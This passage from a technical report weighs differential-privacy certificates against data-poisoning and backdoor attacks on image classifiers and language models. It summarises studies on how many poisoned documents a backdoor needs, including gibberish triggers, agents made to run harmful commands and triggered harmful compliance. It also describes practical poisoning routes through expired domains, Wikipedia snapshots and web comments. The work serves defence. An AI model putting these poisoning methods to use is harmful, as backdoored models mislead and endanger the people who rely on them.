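| 0.01 | 567 | – | 81.2% | 94.8% | 97.4% |

Going from no privacy to ε = 0.01 lowers accuracy by 1.5 points with JFT features and by about ten points with ordinary ImageNet features. Accuracy drops more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 labels instead of ten, the best accuracy falls from 90.6% without privacy to 77.2% at ε = 0.01.

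The accuracy that Mehta and colleagues measured is enough for a rough lower bound on certified accuracy, which they did not measure. Suppose that 97.4% is the average over training runs, so that the average test image gets a wrong label in 2.6% of runs. At ε = 0.01, μ is about 0.0041, and the Gaussian condition covers 250 inserted images for any test image that gets a wrong label in fewer than 15.3% of runs. At most 17% of test images can be mislabeled more often than that, because otherwise the average would exceed 2.6%. For the remaining images, roughly 83%, 250 inserted training images could not displace the correct label.

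None of the CIFAR-10 certificates in the previous section comes close to this result, but it depends heavily on the quality of the features. With ImageNet features, the same argument guarantees about 45% accuracy at 100 poisons and nothing at 250.

Proving which individual predictions are safe still requires many training runs, but here each run is short. Tang and colleagues needed about a minute to train a linear layer on CIFAR-10, so a thousand runs would take less than a day. The defender would also have to account for tuning, because poisons that influence the choice of settings can affect the model in a way that the reported ε doesn't limit. De and colleagues, for example, chose their settings by testing many on the same dataset, and they say that they didn't account for the privacy loss from doing so.

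CIFAR-10 may be an unusually favourable case, because its photographs of animals and vehicles resemble the images in large pretraining collections. Mokhtari and colleagues tested medical images. On 35,126 training photographs of retinas, a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 83.6 without privacy and 69.3 at ε = 1, on a scale where random guessing scores 50. De and colleagues reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 with a similar network, only slightly less than without privacy.

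Mehta and colleagues found that better pretraining mattered more at stricter budgets, but Mokhtari and colleagues found the opposite on chest X-rays. In their tests, a linear layer on simple hand-designed features did best at ε = 1, and pretrained networks overtook it only at larger ε. This is probably because features learned from everyday photographs fit X-rays poorly, and adapting them takes information from the private data. The medical benchmark did not test ε below 1, so any accuracy figure for such images at ε = 0.1 is a guess.

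### What pretraining leaves outside the guarantee

*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports 88.5% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8. The paper states that such results treat the pretraining data as public, so the guarantee protects only the data used for fine-tuning, the later round of training on the task itself. This assumption is reasonable for privacy, since public data contain no secrets to protect. It can be a bad assumption for poisoning, because public data often come from sources that anyone can add to.

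An attacker could, for instance, plant a trigger in the pretraining images so that a cat photograph with the trigger produces the features of a dog. The final layer, trained privately on clean data, would then label that photograph "dog" in nearly every run, so the wrong label would receive a very strong certificate.

Mehta and colleagues removed copies of their fine-tuning and test images from the pretraining data, JFT, which keeps the accuracy comparison fair but doesn't screen for poisons. Outsiders can't check JFT for poisons because Google doesn't release it.

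The smaller the budget, the less the fine-tuning data can influence the model and the more its behaviour depends on pretraining. At ε = 0 the fine-tuning data have no influence, so no number of poisoned examples among them can change the model's answers. Mokhtari and colleagues include this case in their benchmark as a pretrained model that classifies images without having seen any examples of the task. High accuracy at a tiny ε therefore suggests that most of the accuracy comes from pretraining, and an attacker would do better to target the pretraining data.

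Generating private training data has the same weakness when it relies on pretrained models. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings*, from 2025, produces synthetic CIFAR-10 images under a privacy guarantee and uses them to fine-tune an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy barely falls as ε gets smaller, but the classifier still starts from ImageNet, whose photographs an attacker could poison. Tang and colleagues' synthetic pretraining avoids this problem because it uses no collected photographs, but at ε = 0.1 accuracy is 57.1%, compared with 98.4% when pretraining uses real images.

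### Language models

A language model sees most of its training text during pretraining, so a guarantee that covers only fine-tuning leaves out most of the text an attacker could poison. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) shows how much private fine-tuning can depend on pretraining data. Its method uses the private dataset to choose a mixture of public text sources for pretraining, but the guarantee does not cover those sources. On a collection of emails at ε = 1, the chosen mixture lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 13% compared with an even mixture.

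Google pretrained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, with DP-SGD. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe it as the largest open-weight language model trained with DP from the start. They trained it on the data for Google's earlier Gemma 2 models, 13 trillion tokens cut into sequences of 1,024. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence.

They compare the model with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with GPT-2, an older and slightly larger one.

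| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Part of the gap to Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's older Gemma 2 training recipe rather than from privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) finds a similar ordering in longer answers. On science topics, an average of 39.5% of VaultGemma's individual claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2.

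VaultGemma's privacy budget is strict by deep learning standards, but a defender who knows only the published (ε, δ) pair can certify predictions against few poisoned sequences. The group δ is 0.46 for 12 sequences and 3.4 for 13, so the standard formula gives no guarantee for 13 or more, because δ exceeds 1. At p = 0.99, the pair certifies a prediction against only one poisoned sequence. Treating the pair as the guarantee of a single Gaussian mechanism gives μ ≈ 0.33, which extends the certificate to seven sequences.

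The training settings suggest a higher number. A certificate at p = 0.99 depends on events with a probability of about 1%, while the published δ describes events with a probability of about one in ten billion. VaultGemma's noise multiplier is only 0.61, so a rare draw of the noise can expose a sequence almost completely, and such draws push up the ε at that tiny δ. The more likely events are much better protected. For small σ, the Gaussian approximation becomes

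μ ≈ q√(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. With 100,000 steps and batches of about 518,000, μ is roughly 0.047, which would cover about 50 sequences at p = 0.99. This is an estimate, not a proof, because a certificate would need the full curve of (ε, δ) pairs for each group size, as in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks*.

With such a large dataset, the same approximation implies that raising the noise multiplier from 0.61 to about 1.5, or two and a half times as much noise per step, would bring μ down to the 0.0093 needed for 250 sequences if everything else stayed unchanged. Sinha and colleagues report results for only one final model, at ε = 2, so the drop in accuracy has to be extrapolated. Their tool for this builds on *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025),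 which models how computation, privacy and model quality trade off. A version fitted for VaultGemma predicted its final training loss to within 1%, but a defender can't tell from predicted loss how often separate training runs would give the same answer.

Measuring that agreement would require repeating the pretraining many times, and a single run used 2,048 of Google's AI chips, so p = 0.99 is an assumption for VaultGemma. The prediction would also have to be narrow, such as the next word after a fixed prompt, because long answers vary from run to run even when the models are equally good.

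The poison count also refers to sequences, not documents. Sinha and colleagues sampled most sources fewer than three times, but some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. A planted page of 2,000 tokens spans at least two sequences. If it were repeated seven times, it would account for at least 14 changes, more than the standard group formula can handle.

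## How many poisons attacks need, set against the certified counts

The guarantees for the DP-SGD runs examined so far, on CIFAR-10 and for VaultGemma, cover around 50 changes to the training data when 99% of training runs agree. Published backdoor attacks on language models have used between a hundred and several hundred thousand poisoned examples. For simple behaviours, the number needed hardly depends on the size of the dataset.

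### Counts, shares and the attacker's aim

Researchers have usually reported the size of an attack as a share of the training data. In CIFAR-10, 0.1% is 50 images, but in LAION-400M, which has roughly 400 million captioned images, it is about 400,000. A DP certificate depends on the number of poisoned examples, so comparing certificates with attacks requires counts rather than shares.

The number of poisons an attack needs also depends on the attacker's aim. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, distinguishes attacks that lower overall accuracy, targeted attacks that change the model's output on particular inputs, and backdoors.

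The damage from attacks on overall quality depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text with different shares of corrupted tokens and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the share, so a fixed number of poisons does less harm in a larger dataset. If a model responds smoothly to poisoning, the damage should in theory be proportional to the square of the share, so ten times as much data with the same number of poisons would cut the damage to about a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, so the actual reduction varies.

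Backdoors can behave differently because clean data rarely contain the trigger. Once a model has learned a response to the trigger, almost nothing else in the corpus would correct it.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the training data. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

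Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without any later training stage.

The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the text each model wrote. At an increase of 50, the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

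The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens in the run with 13 billion parameters and 0.0035% in the standard run with 600 million. The second share is about 22 times as large, but the results were similar. Earlier work on pretraining assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data, which in 260 billion tokens would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

A set of experiments that took less compute tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack had similar success rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share. It needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batches. The team suspects that a model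 needs a certain number of separate update steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, mixed with poisoned ones that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, using a hundred times as much clean data made little difference to the attack's success rate. They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

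Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisons had been distributed. They also tested only simple behaviours and left open whether complex ones need more data. Their largest dataset held 260 billion tokens, while VaultGemma's held 13 trillion, so assuming that the number of poisons needed stays constant up to VaultGemma's scale means extrapolating by a factor of 50.

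*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, based on a mathematical model with a single neuron. If the neuron cannot learn new features, the trigger's strength must grow with the inverse square root of the poisoned share of the data. If it can, the strength only has to grow with the inverse fourth root, because the neuron learns to detect the trigger. Diluting the poisons 10,000-fold then requires a trigger ten times as strong, rather than a hundred times. Dilution is therefore a weak defence, although with a fixed number of poisons the trigger still has to become somewhat stronger as the dataset grows. For this reason, the model explains a slow rise in the number of poisons needed more naturally than an exactly constant number.

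### Tests with harder behaviours

The number 250 does not apply to every behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent that operates a computer run a harmful command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them in three further stages on clean data.

With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one type of trigger and on 10.5% with another. By the paper's figures, the poisoned tokens amount to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

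The weaker trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run with 2,500 documents, but on 0.8% with roughly 50,000. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to random variation between runs. They did not test the stronger trigger at these lower counts, so it may need far fewer than 500,000 documents.

All their models saw the same amount of data, so the experiment can't show whether the required count grows with the dataset. The backdoor survived all three clean stages, which answers part of the question about later training. Larger models were more vulnerable to the same poisons. With the stronger trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

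*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found, in 161 fine-tuning runs on a tool-using agent, that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a different aim, making a model favour one company over its rival without any trigger. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

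Their figures allow a rough check of the constant-count claim. They used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so a 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and a 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% poison on about 284,000. Preference for the chosen company rose by 9.5 percentage points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger one, although the poisoned share was ten times higher in the smaller model. Other pairs match less well. A 150-million-parameter model with 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted by 16.0 points, while a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 520,000 shifted by only 11.2.

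Most of this effect disappeared after instruction tuning, which trains the model to follow requests. At the highest poison share, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6 in the largest model and from 18.6 to 7.4 in the smallest. Larger models lost more of the poison's effect, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for their agents. A trigger may explain part of the difference, since ordinary text about the two companies can counteract a general preference but not an association with a string that never appears in that text.

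### Images and instruction tuning

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) described an attacker who has no access to the learning system and can only add a few samples to its training set. Later studies measured how many samples such an attacker needs for different kinds of model.

Some of the smallest poison counts come from attacks on contrastive image-text models such as CLIP, which learn to match photographs with captions. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) planted three images among 3 million and made 40% of the trained models give one chosen photograph a chosen false label. They also planted about 300 images, or 0.01% of the data, to create a backdoor that works on any photograph carrying the trigger, and it succeeded 50% of the time.

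In a dataset of 15 million images, 15 poisons changed the label of the chosen photograph only 20% of the time. The attack succeeded half as often as in the smaller dataset, even though the share of poisons was the same and the count was five times as high. The two datasets contain different kinds of images and captions, which may explain some of the difference, but these figures don't fit the idea that an attack needs the same number of poisons at every dataset size.

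Conventional image classifiers seemed to need more. According to Carlini and Terzis, earlier backdoor attacks with correctly labelled poisons used an average of about 1% of the training data, which would be 500 images in CIFAR-10. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports success rates of 96.7% to 100% for backdoors in simple digit and clothing classifiers with 5% to 20% of the data poisoned. The lowest share tested, 5%, is 3,000 images in the full MNIST training set, and fewer might have been enough.

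Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested between 20 and 400 poisoned examples on models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They report that as few as 100 could make a model misjudge the tone of texts that mention a chosen name, even in tasks where the attacker had planted no examples. The error rate on such texts came close to 100% in the models with 3 and 11 billion parameters. The training set held only about 5,000 examples, so 100 poisons made up roughly 2% of it, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of poisons from the effect of their share of the data.

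### How many examples an outsider can place

An attack that needs 250 documents is a practical threat only if someone can get that many into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines two ways to do this.

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the images. Some of the domains have since expired, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. In a local simulation, they replaced only 1,000 images and changed a model's label for a chosen photograph 60% of the time. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. After they notified the maintainers of the ten datasets they studied, six adopted checks that reveal whether an image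 has changed.

The other route is through Wikipedia, because language model developers train on snapshots that the site takes on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even if a moderator removes it from the live page minutes later. As Souly and colleagues summarise the result, an attacker could control up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way. That would be about 8 billion tokens, or 0.27% of Dolma, an open training corpus of 3 trillion tokens.

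Developers also filter what they collect, and Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison would get through if an attacker posted it in comments on ordinary web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a large public web crawl had comment sections, 71.9% of the simulated comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters of an open data pipeline. Together, these rates give each page about a 0.13% chance of adding a poisoned document to the final corpus, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 included. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation, but they tested it only in simulation, and real sites may block mass posting.

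Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks like the one in the 250-document experiment, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims about companies. The poison that needs the fewest documents may therefore be among the easiest to remove.

### Attack counts beside certified counts

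The table lists how many poisons each successful attack used, the pure-DP budget needed to certify against that many at p = 0.99, and the certified counts calculated earlier for the same p. In rows marked with an asterisk, the certificate and the attack concern different models or data.

| Setting | Poisons sufficient in the study | Outcome | ε must be below | Largest certified count for a comparable setting |
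|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, gibberish backdoor (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents | Worked at every model size | 0.016 | About 50 sequences, an estimate for VaultGemma* |
| Pretraining, agent runs a command (Hu and colleagues) | About 500,000 documents | 92.7% or 10.5% of prompts, depending on the trigger | 0.000008 | About 50 sequences, an estimate for VaultGemma* |
| Instruction tuning (Wan and colleagues) | 100 examples | Consistent errors on texts with the trigger | 0.039 | About 50 sequences, an estimate for VaultGemma's pretraining* |
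| Image-text model, one chosen photograph (Carlini and Terzis) | 3 images of 3 million | 40% of models | 1.3 | 48 images, CIFAR-10 classifier* |
| Image-text model, backdoor (Carlini and Terzis) | 300 images of 3 million | 50% success | 0.013 | 48 images, CIFAR-10 classifier* |
| Image-text model, one chosen photograph (Carlini and colleagues) | 1,000 images of 400 million | 60% success | 0.0039 | 48 images, CIFAR-10 classifier* |
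| Image classifier, correctly labelled poisons (average given by Carlini and Terzis) | About 1%, or 500 images in CIFAR-10 | Successful backdoors | 0.0078 | 48 images with DP-SGD, 567 for a final layer on JFT features* |

The gap is larger than the row for the 250-document attack suggests, because VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If documents start at random points in the token stream, each one overlaps about 2.6 sequences on average, so 250 documents change about 660 sequences. That is 13 times the estimated certified count, and the required ε drops from 0.016 to 0.006.

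An ordinary privacy budget would be enough against the three-image attack, since ε = 1 covers three insertions at p = 0.99. But the attack targets contrastive learning, where the loss on one image-caption pair depends on the other pairs in the batch, so clipping each pair's gradient doesn't limit a planted pair's full effect. Standard DP-SGD would need changes before its guarantee applied to a model trained this way.

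The 567 in the last row exceeds the attack's 500 images, but only for an attacker who inserts new images rather than altering existing ones, and only in the data for the final layer.

The attack counts in the table are upper limits on what an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues failed with 100 documents, but someone who designs the documents differently may succeed with fewer. The counts also come from models trained without privacy noise, so poisoning a model trained with DP may take more documents than the table lists.

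A certificate covers every attack of its size, so a defender needs to know only how many poisons an attacker can place, not the fewest that would work. A certificate against 1,000 images would rule out the LAION-400M attack as Carlini and colleagues ran it, but the same $60 would have bought 40,000 images. Covering that many at p = 0.99 requires an ε below 0.0001.

Assuming p = 0.99 may be too pessimistic for some backdoors. Hu and colleagues' clean models never ran the attacker's command on the test prompts, and the true probability that clean training produces a model that runs it could be tiny. But confirming that by sampling would again take far too many training runs.

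### Whether larger datasets help the defender

The number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, which undermines any guarantee stated as a share of the data. Suppose a developer could guarantee correct behaviour if an attacker controls at most 0.0001% of the tokens. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, this would cover only about 155 documents of the kind that Souly and colleagues used, fewer than the 250 that worked. The guarantee would be reassuring if attackers needed 0.1% of the tokens.

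The same finding helps DP. If the number of poisons stays at 250, the required budget stays at ε = 0.016 or μ = 0.0093 however large the dataset becomes, while the noise in an average over n records shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A guarantee that ruins a model trained on 50,000 examples might therefore do almost no harm to one trained on 50 billion.

The gain for a neural network depends on how the developer uses the extra data. By the earlier formula, the noise per coordinate is proportional to √T/n, where T is the number of training steps. Suppose the dataset grows a hundredfold. If the batches grow and the number of steps stays the same, the noise falls a hundredfold. If the batch size stays the same and the number of steps grows a hundredfold, the noise falls only tenfold.

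Developers also tend to use more data to train larger models. A model with a hundred times as many parameters has a noise vector ten times as long for the same noise per coordinate. The total noise then falls tenfold if the extra data goes into larger batches, but doesn't fall if it goes into more steps. Although the length of the noise vector is only a rough guide to accuracy, the 1/n rule for averages overstates what a developer gains by scaling up data and model together.

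The argument also requires that the poison count stay near 250 well beyond the sizes Souly and colleagues tested, that training runs keep agreeing on the answer despite the noise, and that the poisoned documents not be duplicated on their way into the dataset.

VaultGemma is the closest thing to a test at scale. Its training settings give an estimated coverage of 50 changes, about the same as the CIFAR-10 run's 48, with a noise multiplier of 0.61 instead of 3. The lower noise is consistent with the argument, since VaultGemma had about 250,000 times as many records. But the model still performs like non-private models from about five years earlier, so even with a corpus of 13 trillion tokens, this level of coverage reduced performance.

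Under the same approximation, covering the 660 sequences that 250 documents would affect requires a noise multiplier of about 3.7, six times what Google used. Only one model has been published, so the harm from that extra noise is unknown. Testing the argument properly would require training similar models on datasets of different sizes, with the privacy budget fixed at the level needed for 250 documents, and measuring their accuracy and how often repeated runs agree.

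Growing datasets help voting defences too. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies Deep Partition Aggregation to text by treating each next token as a label on which the models vote. Splitting 13 trillion tokens among 1,000 models would give each one 13 billion, enough for 650 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. If 750 models chose one token and 250 chose another, the winner could withstand 250 poisoned documents, provided that each document went to only one model and a tie went to the original winner. Training all 1,000 models would take less computation than training a single model with a billion parameters on one pass over the same data. But every token of every answer would need votes from all 1,000 models, and the guarantee would apply to only one token at a time.

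With both DP and voting, a larger dataset no longer helps if the number of examples an attacker can poison grows with it. Souly and colleagues point out that a larger corpus draws on more sources, which gives attackers more places to plant text. An attacker who can always place 0.01% of the data would control about 1.3 million of VaultGemma's 12.7 billion sequences. A certificate at p = 0.99 would then need an ε below 0.000003, and making the dataset ten times larger would lower that limit tenfold.

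## Whether a model without a guarantee is easily poisoned

The DP bound for an accurate model is vacuous at the sizes of most published attacks, but those attacks could still fail. Another proof might rule them out. Even if no proof can rule them out for every dataset, they may fail on the particular dataset that the attacker faces.

For the yes-or-no algorithm described earlier, the group formula is vacuous at 250 poisons, but a better analysis shows that they can have no more effect than one.

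In other cases, attacks can still fail even though no better privacy bound exists. Suppose an algorithm publishes whichever of two answers gets more votes, without adding noise, and "no" wins ties. If the vote is tied, one extra "yes" always changes the result. A privacy guarantee has to hold for every dataset, including tied ones, so every valid guarantee for this algorithm has δ = 1 and rules out nothing. But if 900 people vote "no" and 100 vote "yes", "no" still wins by 900 to 350 after an attacker adds 250 "yes" votes.

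If an attack with k poisons succeeds, no valid bound can rule out that success. Experiments can therefore show where protection ends, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a stronger one would also fail.

### Attacks on private regression

Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of differentially private learner. One adds a random term to the loss before minimising it (objective perturbation), and the other trains normally and then adds noise to the finished parameters (output perturbation). The attacker could alter up to k training points but not insert or delete any, and had to keep every point within the learner's input range.

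In the most effective version of the attack, the attacker first worked out how they would move the whole dataset, with a penalty for large changes, and selected the k points that moved furthest. They then adjusted those points by gradient descent, drawing new noise at each step so that the poisons worked on average over the learner's randomness.

The main test used 317 artificial points in two dimensions and private logistic regression at ε = 0.1. As the number of altered points rose from 20 to 100, the attacker's cost fell for each of three goals: raising the model's error, making it predict false labels and moving its parameters to a chosen target. Altering 10 points achieved little. When the goal was to move the parameters, the expected cost was 3.43 with 10 points altered and 1.20 with all 317 altered. Under the theorem, 317 changes could have reduced the cost on clean data by a factor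 of about 6 × 10¹³.

The noise explains much of this gap. Ma and colleagues also measured the cost on a dataset from which ordinary logistic regression learns exactly the target parameters. Without noise the cost would be zero, but with noise it was 2.12, because the parameters learned in individual training runs scattered widely around the target. An attacker can move the centre of that scatter but has much less control over its width.

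They then attacked models trained on real data. With data on 310 orthopaedic patients, again at ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to make the model classify ten similar patients with abnormal spines as normal. The attack brought the average loss on the false labels below 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both labels equal probability. With data on 1,598 red wines, the attacker tried to make private ridge regression give a low-quality wine a high score. Altering 100 samples, or 6.3% of the data, cut the attacker's cost substantially at ε = 1. At that privacy budget, the theorem's lower limit on the cost after 100 changes is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the cost on clean data.

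The attacks fell short of the theoretical limit in every experiment. Ma and colleagues give two possible reasons. The limit is derived only from the privacy property, so analyzing the specific learner might give a tighter limit. Or their attacks may have been too weak. The scatter around the target supports the first explanation, at least for that goal, but it doesn't rule out stronger attacks.

These experiments also don't show that private learners are easy to poison. In the artificial dataset, 100 points are almost a third of the data, and an attacker who controls that much of it could mislead most learners.

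### Measuring influence by planting examples

When Jagielski and colleagues planted poisons to estimate the true ε of DP-SGD, they were using a procedure known as auditing. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a model trains on clean data or on data with k planted poisons, and a distinguisher has to guess which from the finished model. Under pure DP, the distinguisher can be right at most e^(kε) times as often as it is wrong. If A is its accuracy, then A ≤ e^(kε) · (1 − A), which gives

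A ≤ e^(kε)/(1 + e^(kε)).

At ε = 0.1, a distinguisher's accuracy can be at most 52.5% with one poison and 69% with eight. A higher accuracy disproves the claimed ε. For example, an accuracy of 90% with four poisons would imply that ε is at least (ln 9)/4, or about 0.55.

In the actual test, they trained 500 models with the poisons and 500 without, and used them to choose a threshold for how strongly a model had learned the planted example. They then trained another 500 of each kind, counted how many passed the threshold, and used the two counts to calculate a lower limit on ε with 99% confidence. Even if the threshold separates the models perfectly, this number of runs can only show that kε is at least 4.54, so with eight poisons (k = 8) the largest ε the test can detect is 0.57.

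Ordinary backdoor poisons did badly in this test because they rely on large gradients, which DP-SGD clips. Jagielski and colleagues designed a poison that clipping affects less. They found the direction in which the clean images vary least, made an input that points in that direction, and gave it the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Even with a small gradient, such an example has an effect on the model that clean data rarely produce.

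On Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, the new poison showed that ε was at least 0.46 for a small network with a proven ε of 4. An earlier method, which tries to infer whether a record was in the training data, gave a lower bound of only 0.04. If the true ε were 0.46, the majority condition at p = 0.99 would cover eight poisons, compared with none at ε = 4.

The measured values depended heavily on the randomness of the network's initial weights, which the privacy analysis ignores by assuming that the attacker knows them. The table gives the measured lower limits for a small network that separates T-shirts from trousers, with a clipping threshold of 1.

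| Proven ε | Fixed starting weights | Usual random weights | Random weights with doubled spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| No noise, so no finite ε | 4.54 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

All of these networks reached 96% to 98% accuracy on their training data, and none of those in the last row has a privacy guarantee. With fixed starting weights, the distinguisher separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly, but with widely spread random weights it could barely separate them. The measured influence of poisoning can therefore vary widely among models without a guarantee.

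Random starting weights aren't a reliable defence, though. On Purchase-100, where training ran longer, the measured limit without noise was 3.08 with the usual random weights and the same clipping threshold.

An audit can also detect poisons whose effects are too small to be useful to an attacker. A planted example may lower the model's loss on one strange input just enough for a statistical test to detect, without changing any answer a user would see. A high measured ε shows that the poisons have an effect, but not that an attacker can turn that effect into a working backdoor.

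### What tighter audits found

Later audits closed most of the gap between measured and proven ε. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that measured values now come within about 30% of the proven ones under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker.

The privacy proof assumes the attacker has information that someone who posts poisoned web pages would not have. It lets the attacker see every intermediate model, an assumption that may reflect only the limits of known proof techniques, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025). Ertan and van Dijk add that analyses usually also give the attacker the sum of everyone else's clipped gradients.

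The first nearly tight audits used an even stronger attacker, who could choose the planted example's gradient at every step. But Modi and colleagues cite later work that came close to the proven ε with access only to the final model, in one case with an ordinary image as the planted example. So a defender can't assume the proven ε is far too pessimistic just because real attackers see less.

These results are about one planted example and don't show that 250 planted examples would reinforce one another as the group bound assumes. The yes-or-no algorithm would also give a tight audit with one planted record, even though adding more records has no further effect.

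Modi and colleagues then changed DP-SGD so that existing audits found almost nothing. Their version repeatedly uses the current private model to score how unusual each training example is, and drops the most unusual ones. They prove that datasets differing in one example still differ in at most one after this filtering, so the proven ε stays the same. Accuracy hardly fell, but the measured ε dropped to about 0 in their main tests, which used planted images and examined only the final model.

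The filtered and unfiltered versions have the same proven ε, so the group formula becomes vacuous at the same number of poisons for both. Yet they differ greatly in how vulnerable they are under known tests. Modi and colleagues say that either the filtered version is more private than its proof shows, or the existing tests miss something. They warn that a low measured ε doesn't guarantee protection against all attacks, and they expect the measured value to rise as auditors develop new attacks.

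### DP-SGD as a practical defence

A defender may care less about ε than about whether a known attack still works. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) tested this with an attack meant to make a network mislabel one chosen photograph. The attacker makes small changes to training images but leaves their labels correct. The attacker chooses these changes so that training on the images shifts the network's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the target photograph with the false label would.

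On CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 1% of the training set, or 500 images, and changed each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. About 90% of the networks trained without a defence gave the target photograph the false label. Filters for unusual training images did little better than guessing, because the poisoned images looked like clean ones to the network.

DP-SGD weakened the attack, and Geiping and colleagues describe strong differential privacy as the only existing defence that could partly do so. But pushing the success rate below 15% reduced accuracy on clean images by more than 20 percentage points. Part of that loss may now be avoidable, since De and colleagues reached much higher accuracy with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 two years later, but they didn't test whether their models resist this attack.

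Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) got a much more favourable result with a different attack. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, they added a small square patch to images from one class and relabelled them as another. They used a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its final layers on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the network gave the false label to 98.1% of patched test images from that class, and its accuracy on clean images was 91.24%.

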